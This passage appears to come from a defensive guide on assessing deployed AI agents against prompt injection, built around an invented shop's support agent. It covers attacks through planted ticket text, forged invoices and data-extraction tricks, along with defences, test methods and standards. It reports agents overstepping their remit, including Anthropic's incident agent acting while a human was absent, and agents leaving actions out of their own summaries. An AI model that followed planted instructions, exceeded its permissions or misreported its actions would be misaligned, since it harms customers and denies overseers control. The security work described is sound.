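| DRIFT | Departures from a plan based on the request | 18.3% |
| PFI | The agent's view of untrusted text | 15.0% |
| Progent | Tool calls, under a policy based on the request | 6.7% |
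| CaMeL | The sequence of actions and the origin of values | 0% |

With ROPE, this agent therefore completed about a fifth fewer tasks than it could without it. The attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 0.3% with ROPE, and to 3.2% with DRIFT. When an automated attacker revised its text against the running defence, ROPE's results hardly changed, but the attack success rate against DRIFT with another model, Qwen3-235B, rose from 7.1% to 28.5%. All four models are old by late-2026 standards, and a newer one might do better with or without a defence.

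The failures help explain the lost usefulness. In one task, the user wanted to send a summary of a link back to Lily, the colleague who had emailed it. DRIFT made its plan before the agent opened the inbox, and the plan contained a guessed address for her. The software then rejected her real address because it didn't match. In another task, with no attacker present, PFI hid the intended recipient's address, so the agent made one up and sent the user's SSH keys to it.

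Requests that leave the choice of action to an email were hard for every defence. The shop's standing request is one of these, so the average figures probably overstate how well such systems would handle it.

Checking the values that go into an action doesn't determine what an email may reveal. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stranger can extract private facts without planting instructions in the usual sense. In one attack, the stranger shares a page that mixes true and invented claims about somebody and asks the agent to tidy it. The stranger can then identify the true claims because the agent refuses to delete them.

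Their defence, FlowSeal, labels each sensitive record with its owner and checks every attempt to write or share, and these checks run outside the conversation that the stranger controls. Across eight attacks, it limited leaks to between 0 and 3.3% of the protected items. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. One step depends on a model, which compares the protected records with the proposed text but isn't given the stranger's messages. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so these results support checking disclosures outside the agent but don't show that FlowSeal withstands planted instructions.

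### What agent software has adopted

In spring 2026, McKerchar found that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the reader-actor split, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI as examples. Microsoft then took a partial step on May 20 by announcing information-flow control in Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers who build agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). The feature is based on Fides, Costa and colleagues' research system.

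Developers label each source, and the framework tracks the labels and checks them before each tool runs. By default, it also replaces untrusted text with a placeholder and sends the text to a second model that has no tools. If a tool call breaks a rule, the framework can block it or ask a person.

Microsoft marks the feature as experimental, and developers have to turn it on. If a developer forgets to label a source, the feature treats it as trusted and public, so one missing label can leave an attack path open without warning. Its labels also spread through the whole run, as strict labels do, unless the developer removes the untrusted text. The second model adds cost and means the main agent works from summaries.

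Another Microsoft post, *Information-flow control*, discusses how to build such checks into systems based on GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. It describes an integration, not a standard Copilot feature. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code judges whether each action looks dangerous instead of enforcing rules about where the action's values came from. A team that builds its own agent can now get information-flow control from a major vendor, but a finished product may not include it.

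### Redesigning the support agent's worst path

The support agent's worst path runs from a ticket, through other customers' records, to an email. The shop can close it without a new architecture, but it needs several changes together:

- The software gives each session a credential for the ticket's customer only, based on an authenticated sender address.
- The mail service sends the agent's replies only to the email address on that customer's record, and removes outside images and links.
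- The agent loses permission to change email addresses. Otherwise planted text could change the address on a record and then have the agent write to it.
- Messages to the courier use a template, and the software fills in the parcel number.

A malicious ticket can then reach only its sender's record. Text planted on the known-faults page can still influence a session about another customer, but the agent can send that customer's details only to her. The number of customers whose records a stranger could get by email falls from 40,000 to none. The mail rule also stops forged invoices from reaching the invoice mailbox. Supplier prices remain exposed until the engineer limits the agent to the 14 wiki pages it uses.

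These changes leave the refund decision with a model that has read the ticket. To separate that as well, the shop could rebuild the work around a reader:

1. The software identifies the customer and fetches her orders.
2. A reader without tools looks at the ticket, the photograph and the orders. It returns the kind of problem, the item concerned, and whether the photograph shows damage. It chooses each answer from a list.
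3. For damaged goods, ordinary code checks that the item is within the 30-day limit and that nobody has refunded it already.
4. The code takes the price from the order system and requests the refund. The payment service applies the daily cap.
5. The code sends a standard reply and saves a short category in the customer's record in place of a free-text remark.

In this version, the actor is ordinary code, and no language model can call the tools. The kettle ticket still ends in a $64 refund, and nothing the customer writes can raise it to $190. She can still lie about the damage, and text planted in the photograph might lead the reader to accept her claim, but the most she can get is the price of something she bought in the last 30 days.

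Suppose that 1,000 recent tickets divide as follows (the numbers are invented, like the shop).

| Kind of ticket | Number | With the quick changes | With the reader as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged, late or wrong goods, sent from the address on the order | 640 | No difference | The same outcome, in standard wording |
| Questions about products or policy | 170 | No difference | The customer gets a help article in place of a tailored answer |
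| Sent from an address that isn't on the order | 70 | The customer enters a code that the shop sends to the address on the order | The same extra step |
| Changes of delivery address | 60 | No difference | The customer makes the change herself after logging in |
| Several problems at once, or a request for a partial refund | 60 | No difference | Staff handle the ticket |

The quick changes inconvenience 70 customers in 1,000 and remove the one harm the shop could never undo, so it should make them at once. The reader adds a step for another 60 customers and sends 60 tickets to staff. At five minutes each, that is five hours of work per 1,000 tickets, on top of the engineering and the blander replies. With the daily cap in place, the shop can weigh these drawbacks against what it expects to lose in undeserved refunds. But the redesign also stops a delivery note from triggering an address change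 that lets someone steal a parcel, which the refund cap doesn't cover. If the shop doesn't want the whole redesign, it can still prevent this by moving address changes to the customer's account page.

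## How is the assessment run, tested and kept current on live agents?

The hypothetical shop's engineer could choose those changes quickly because the map and the graded list of paths already existed. A team with neither can reach the same point in ten steps.

| Step | Who takes part | Evidence needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the agents | Security lead, IT, heads of department | Service accounts, authorised apps, bills from model providers | A list that includes pilots and unofficial agents |
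| 2. Choose the first | Security lead | A short account of what each agent reads and does | A ranked list |
| 3. Name an owner | The manager who pays for the agent | Who can revoke its access | One named person |
| 4. Build the map | Owner and the agent's users | Tool settings, credentials, access grants, logs | What the agent reads and affects, and who writes what it reads |
| 5. Rate the harm | Owner, and the staff who would deal with the damage | Enforced limits, numbers of records, sums of money | The worst outcome of each action |
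| 6. Trace the paths | Owner, and somebody who did not build the agent | The map | A graded list of paths |
| 7. Restrict the worst path | Owner | The grade and the harm | A removed permission, a cap or a rule |
| 8. Test | Owner and a tester | A staging copy and dummy records | A result for each boundary |
| 9. Decide | Whoever has authority to accept the remaining loss | The results of steps 4 to 8 | Accept, restrict or switch off |
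| 10. Record | Owner | The decision and the reasons for it | One page with a review date |

The owner restricts the path before testing it because a proper test can take days to set up, and the path would otherwise stay open in the meantime. The owner can lift the restriction if it proves unnecessary, but can't undo a leak. Before restricting the path, the owner should save the logs and a copy of the current settings, in case the logs show an attack.

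### Finding the agents and choosing the first

Clinton warns security leaders that one of their employees has already connected an agent to something without telling them, so asking heads of department will miss some agents. Checking which apps staff have authorised to open their mailboxes, and looking for payments and network traffic to model providers, will reveal others. Clinton also attributes most unofficial adoption to an approval process that is too slow. If the security lead switches off the first agent that someone reports, staff will probably report few others.

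Fully assessing each of dozens of agents could take months. Two questions are enough to rank them: whether an outsider can write anything the agent reads, and what is the worst thing the agent could complete without a person's approval. If nobody knows an answer, the team should assume the worse one until somebody finds out.

Clinton uses the first question as a shortcut. If an agent takes in no untrusted content, he puts the agent-specific risk near zero and advises moving quickly. This removes many agents from the assessment, but the answer depends on tracing second-hand text correctly, so the team should inspect the saved context of a few sessions before relying on it.

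Microsoft advises ranking the rest by impact alone and using likelihood to choose the response. Multiplying the two can make a severe risk look minor. At a very large scale, something that happens once in a million interactions may also happen thousands of times a day. The shop handles far fewer interactions, but the advice still applies because an attacker can keep trying.

Suppose the shop has two other agents. One drafts product descriptions from manufacturers' leaflets, and staff publish them. The other reads sales totals and suggests what to reorder. The support agent is assessed first, because strangers write to it all day and it can disclose information on its own, which can't be undone.

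### Two published procedures compared

Clinton's team asks four questions about each proposed agent:

1. What untrusted content does it take in?
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
3. What is the blast radius if it is misaligned?
4. What can the team observe?

A team can answer the four questions in one meeting, and Clinton wants the meeting to produce conditions for approval, not a verdict. For the support agent, the answers would be alarming, because it reads strangers' tickets, can issue refunds and send email under a shared account, and has access to every customer's data. But the questions don't cover the controls that would keep a malicious ticket from triggering a refund. Clinton deals with controls in a separate list of seven requirements. The questions also leave out who owns the agent, whether anyone has tested its limits, and when to repeat the assessment.

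OpenAI's first-actions checklist covers more of the work around an assessment in seven items: keep an inventory, rank agents by potential impact, set conditions for expansion, limit authority to the task, test the safeguards, reassess after meaningful changes, and prepare to intervene. It also requires an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers.

Under the checklist, teams consider what can influence an agent's decisions only when deciding whether to expand its reach. An agent that hasn't changed for a year could miss this check, although OpenAI raises the question elsewhere in the same guide. The checklist also doesn't specify who may accept the remaining risk. Neither procedure includes searching old logs for past attacks, which is understandable because both are mainly for deciding whether to deploy an agent or expand its reach.

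The four questions and the checklist fit together reasonably well. The questions are quick enough for ranking, and the checklist describes what should exist at the end, but the path search has to come from another source. OpenAI suggests starting with separate components, such as credentials, the runtime and the tools. This is a sensible way to fill in the map but doesn't show how the entries connect.

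Neither publication reports whether agents reviewed this way have had fewer incidents than others. Both companies also sell agents, so they have an interest in showing that customers can manage the risk.

### What is different when the agent is already running

A team can refuse permission before launch without taking anything away from anyone, but after six months the shop's staff rely on the agent. Answering 1,000 tickets by hand, at five minutes each, would take the support team about 83 hours. Blocking something people need also encourages workarounds. OpenAI recommends that when a limit stops a task, operators be able to see which limit it was and what evidence would justify an exception.

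The agent's permissions have probably grown too. Each addition, such as letting it write to the courier, may have made sense alone, but perhaps nobody has reviewed them together. For each permission, the owner should ask when it was added, who asked for it, and whether the agent still needs it for its work.

The agent's saved remarks may already contain planted text, which a restriction on new tickets would not remove. The engineer therefore has to review the existing remarks or keep the agent from reading them.

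### Looking for past attempts in the logs

A running agent has one advantage over a planned one, because its logs may show that somebody has already tried. These signs deserve a closer look:

- A session opens the record of a customer who did not send the ticket.
- A refund differs from the item's price, falls just below a limit, or is one of several on the same order.
- An email goes to an address that appears only in text the agent has just read.
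- The agent calls a rarely used tool soon after opening a particular file or page.
- A boundary blocks or holds the same kind of request several times.
- Near-identical messages arrive with small changes in wording.
- The tool log contains an action that the agent left out of its own summary.

Most search hits will be innocent, so the people who use the agent should help read them. Suppose the engineer searches the shop's six weeks of logs for refund requests that don't match the item's price and gets 41. Staff recognise 37 as refunds for missing parts or postage. The other four came from one sender in a single evening, each with a slightly different version of the same invoice attached. The agent ignored the first three. After the fourth, it requested a $230 refund for a $45 toaster. The payment service held the request because it was over $200, but would have let a $190 refund through.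 A supervisor rejected the request as the agent's mistake and didn't look into it further.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends taking records of an agent's actions from the systems it acted on and keeping them where the agent can't reach them. It also advises investigators to treat the agent's own account as an unverified claim. At the shop, that means trusting the payment service's log over the agent's note that it refunded $64.

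The same article reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. Those agents were in training or evaluation, so the delays don't predict how long discovery would take at a shop. But both were longer than the six weeks for which the shop keeps its logs.

Longer retention means keeping more of what customers wrote. OpenAI suggests keeping as little content as possible while preserving the references and decision data that an investigator needs. The shop could keep amounts, recipients, record numbers and blocked requests for a year, but full messages for a much shorter time.

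Finding no attacks in the logs does not prove that the agent was never manipulated. A refund of the correct price for damage that never happened looks the same as a genuine refund, and attacks that predate the oldest log will not appear in the search.

### Testing without hurting anyone

OpenAI recommends testing with malicious instructions in retrieved content and with inappropriate tool calls, and confirming at the boundary that the control works. The result to record is therefore whether the boundary held. If the model ignored the malicious instructions, that run never reached the boundary and so did not test it.

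Most of this testing can be done without the model. The tester uses the agent's own credentials to send the requests a manipulated model would send, such as a request for customer B's record during a session for customer A. A permission check should give the same answer every time, so a few tries are enough. Testing through the model is much slower, because if planted text works 2% of the time, the tester needs 50 attempts on average to reach the permission check once. The tester should still do a few complete runs afterwards, starting from a planted ticket, because the real software may take a route the tester did not know about.

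The safest place for these tests is a staging copy, a second installation with the same model version, prompt, tools and limits, connected to a separate database and to the payment service's test mode. The limits are the easiest part to lose in copying. If the payment service doesn't apply the daily cap in test mode, the shop has to test the cap in production. It could ask the payment company to lower the cap to $5 for ten minutes one night, then request six $1 refunds on orders it had placed itself, the sixth of which should fail.

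The staging database needs at least two invented customers, each with a marker such as an order number that exists nowhere else. If customer B's marker appears in a message to customer A, the agent has leaked B's data to A. The agent might paraphrase or encode the marker, so the tester also checks the database's log to see whether A's session opened B's record.

Any outside destination in the test should be a mailbox or web domain that the team owns. The planted text contains an instruction to take a harmless action, such as adding an agreed word to a dummy record, instead of a harmful one. The harmless action must need the same permission as the harmful one, or the test will check a different security boundary.

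After the test, the tester removes the planted text from every wiki page, comment and mailbox. The tester should also keep the wording private, because someone apparently copied the Cline attack from a researcher's public test repository.

The team also has to test whether it can stop the agent. OpenAI says that stopping a task may leave a valid access token with another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't halt work already under way. Responders need to do both. Suppose that in the shop's first drill, the session credential still opens the customer's record 40 minutes after somebody stopped the agent. The engineer adds a step to revoke the credential at the database, then repeats the drill.

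The shop should run at least one drill late at night, since an attacker can choose the hour. The time the drill takes can then replace the six-hour guess in the loss calculation.

### Why a count of successful attacks can mislead

Vendors often describe their testing by the number of attacks they tried or found. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), a study from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, gives a reason to ask for more than that number. In the study, the agent retrained on more attacks was easier to hijack. The attacks came from two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%.

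The researchers tested each retrained copy with three new attacks on 40 tasks from a different benchmark. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with two kinds of training, by reward (the model practises and receives a score) and by imitation (it copies recorded good behaviour). The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. The last column is for the researchers' own attack tool, PIPETTE-Red, which receives an extra reward for finding a new technique.

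| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, by reward | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, by imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, by reward | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, by imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The gap between PISmith and RL-Hammer is large only in the first row. The other gaps are one or two tasks, and the one in the second row is in the opposite direction. Even the large gap is uncertain, since treating the two results as independent samples gives it a 95% interval of about zero to 41 percentage points. These results are weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse training material than RL-Hammer's, and better evidence that finding many more attacks doesn't guarantee a stronger defence.

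He et al. partly blame the repetition of a few tricks, such as telling the agent that its user's task is already finished. PIPETTE-Red found the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and produced the strongest defence in every row, so a large collection does no harm if it is also varied. This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, because the collections also differed in size and sampling, and a language model scored their variety. Help Net Security notes that nobody has checked those scores against human judgement.

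Retraining can also make the agent worse at its ordinary work. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of clean tasks before training and 15.5% after learning by imitation from RL-Hammer's attacks. A customer should therefore ask a vendor how many distinct attack techniques its testing covered and how often the retrained agent still completes ordinary tasks.

The same caution applies to a team's own results. If the shop tests a thousand rewordings of one ticket that asks for too large a refund, it has tested only one path. It should count the paths it has tested and list the ones it hasn't.

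### Who may accept the risk that remains

After the tests, someone has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, restrict the agent further, or switch it off. Clinton describes accepting risk as a deliberate act by people with the authority to do it. The agent's owner may have built it and will usually want to keep it, so the owner should recommend an option and leave the decision to someone else.

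Authority to accept a risk depends on who would bear the loss. At the shop, the head of finance can accept the risk of undeserved refunds because they come out of a budget she controls. If the payment service caps refunds at $2,000 a day and she reviews them every Monday, an attacker could take up to $14,000 between reviews. She might accept that figure or ask for a lower cap.

When a stranger gets customers' records, the customers bear most of the loss. The shop's director can answer for the company's share, including its legal duties, but the customers haven't agreed to theirs. Microsoft holds that some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit, and that a team should rethink any feature it can't defend without unacceptable harm to the people affected. If the shop can't limit which records a session can open, it should stop the agent from reading the database until it can.

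Operators can switch off part of an agent. For Claude Cowork, Clinton describes a switch that disables connectors for the whole organisation at once, and narrower controls that remove a group's access or block writing through one connector. He wants all of these controls in the response plan before anyone needs them. The shop could likewise withdraw the refund tool, limit the agent to drafting emails, or stop all sessions and send the queue to staff.

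Shutting the agent down completely makes sense when the logs suggest that someone is using an open attack path, or when the harm would be irreversible and the team can't add a boundary soon. The team should then write down the conditions for restarting it. Otherwise, people tend to turn it back on once enough work has piled up.

### When to assess again

OpenAI calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment. An experience at Anthropic suggests that a change of model should also prompt a review.

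Anthropic's incident-response agent had already been assessed using the four questions when it first asked a second agent to write a code fix. Only the model had changed, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Clinton reports that the agent noted in its recorded reasoning that it had done what people had asked, that the human was absent, and that it might be able to fix the problem. Staff reconstructed this from the logs afterwards.

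In the review, a Slack message had counted as a small action, but it became a larger one once the model inferred who else was reading Slack. Clinton concludes that teams should set limits on access and actions, and not rely on what they believe today's model can't do. A new model should not be able to break such limits, but it may find routes the team did not map, so the team should recheck everything that reads the agent's output whenever the model changes.

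Other changes call for smaller repeats:

- A new tool, or an update that adds an action to an old one, means rating the harm again and checking the new combinations.
- For a new source, or a new group of people who can edit an existing one, the owner traces the read paths again.
- A wider permission or a raised limit requires a new test of that boundary.
- A new agent or automatic process that reads what this agent writes adds arrows to the map, even if nobody has touched the agent itself.
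- After an incident or a blocked attempt, the team checks whether the attacker could have taken another path.

People forget to report such changes, so the record also needs an expiry date. Clinton thinks a risk register that people review every quarter is too slow for systems like these and recommends automating it. A small company can do part of this with a daily script that compares the agent's tools, permissions and model version with those in the record and emails the owner any differences.

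### What NIST and OWASP ask for

Official guidance covers only parts of this procedure so far. NIST keeps a large catalogue of security controls and publishes overlays, which select and adapt those controls for a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists planned overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. (A September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) In October 2026, the only overlay available on the page, even in outline, was for predictive systems.

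Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists several of the most repeated requests in submissions to NIST: an overlay for agents, an enforcement layer that follows fixed rules, credentials with narrow scope, monitoring that allows rollback, and human oversight that increases with the risk.

NIST's most relevant advice for a live agent is its ten principles on agent identity from October 27, 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles give each agent its own accountable identity and keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and require a record of its actions that the agent cannot alter. NIST writes that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and acknowledges that current standards and technology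 don't fully meet every principle.

Eleven days earlier, NIST and two other US agencies had published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that these include conducting a structured risk assessment before deployment and starting or resuming only when leadership is satisfied.

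The practices define a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without anyone's instruction, and they count an attacker's planted text as an instruction. The $230 refund request would therefore fall outside the definition. OpenAI's definition of an agent incident would include the request, because it covers a failure or misuse that creates, or could plausibly create, an unauthorised effect. The shop should use this wider definition, or its staff may file the next such request as a mistake too.

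MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to adapt its main incident-response guide to AI, with related guidance on autonomous agents and possibly on logging.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a Top 10 for agentic applications for 2026. According to a summary by the security company Aikido, the list's principle of "least agency" means granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The first risk on the list is agent goal hijack, where an attacker alters what the agent is trying to achieve. The list helps a team name what it finds, but the team could tick off all ten entries without tracing how an attack could move through its own systems.

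In joint guidance, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre also published, the US and its allies ask organisations to deploy agents in stages and keep assessing them as threats change (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). According to CyberScoop, the central message is that organisations should fit agents into the security frameworks and governance they already have. For the shop, this could be as simple as keeping the agent's record with its other risk records and reviewing them at the same meeting.

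### The support agent's record

The shop chose the quick changes and postponed the redesign that would add a separate reader. The engineer also moved address changes to the customers' account page and replaced the agent's free-text remarks with a short list of categories. The record fits on one page and, like the rest of the example, is invented.

| Entry | Support agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Resolve customers' tickets |
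| Owner | Integrations engineer, who can stop the agent and revoke its access |
| Model | The exact version used in the tests; automatic upgrades are off |
| Untrusted sources | Tickets, attachments, customers' names and delivery notes, old remarks, the known-faults page, payment replies |
| Worst outcome found | A stranger obtains the records of 40,000 customers by email |
| Past attempts | Four tickets from one sender; the payment service held a $230 refund request |
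| Restrictions added | Each session opens one customer's record; replies go only to the address on it, without outside images or links; courier messages use a template; refunds stop at the order's price and at $2,000 a day; the agent reads 14 wiki pages and can't change addresses |
| Boundary tests | The database refused a second customer's record; the mail service refused an outside address; the payment service refused refunds above both limits |
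| Stop drill | Failed at first, because a credential stayed valid for 40 minutes; passed after a fix |
| Still open | Undeserved refunds up to the order's price; false statements in replies to customers |
| Not tested | Text hidden in photographs; staff still have to check remarks saved before the change |
| Decision | Keep running with the restrictions |
| Accepted by | Head of finance, for refund losses of up to $14,000 between weekly reviews; director, for false statements in replies |
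| Stop at once if | A session opens a second customer's record, or refunds reach the daily cap two days running |
| Assess again | In three months, or on any change to the model, tools, sources, permissions or systems that read the agent's output |
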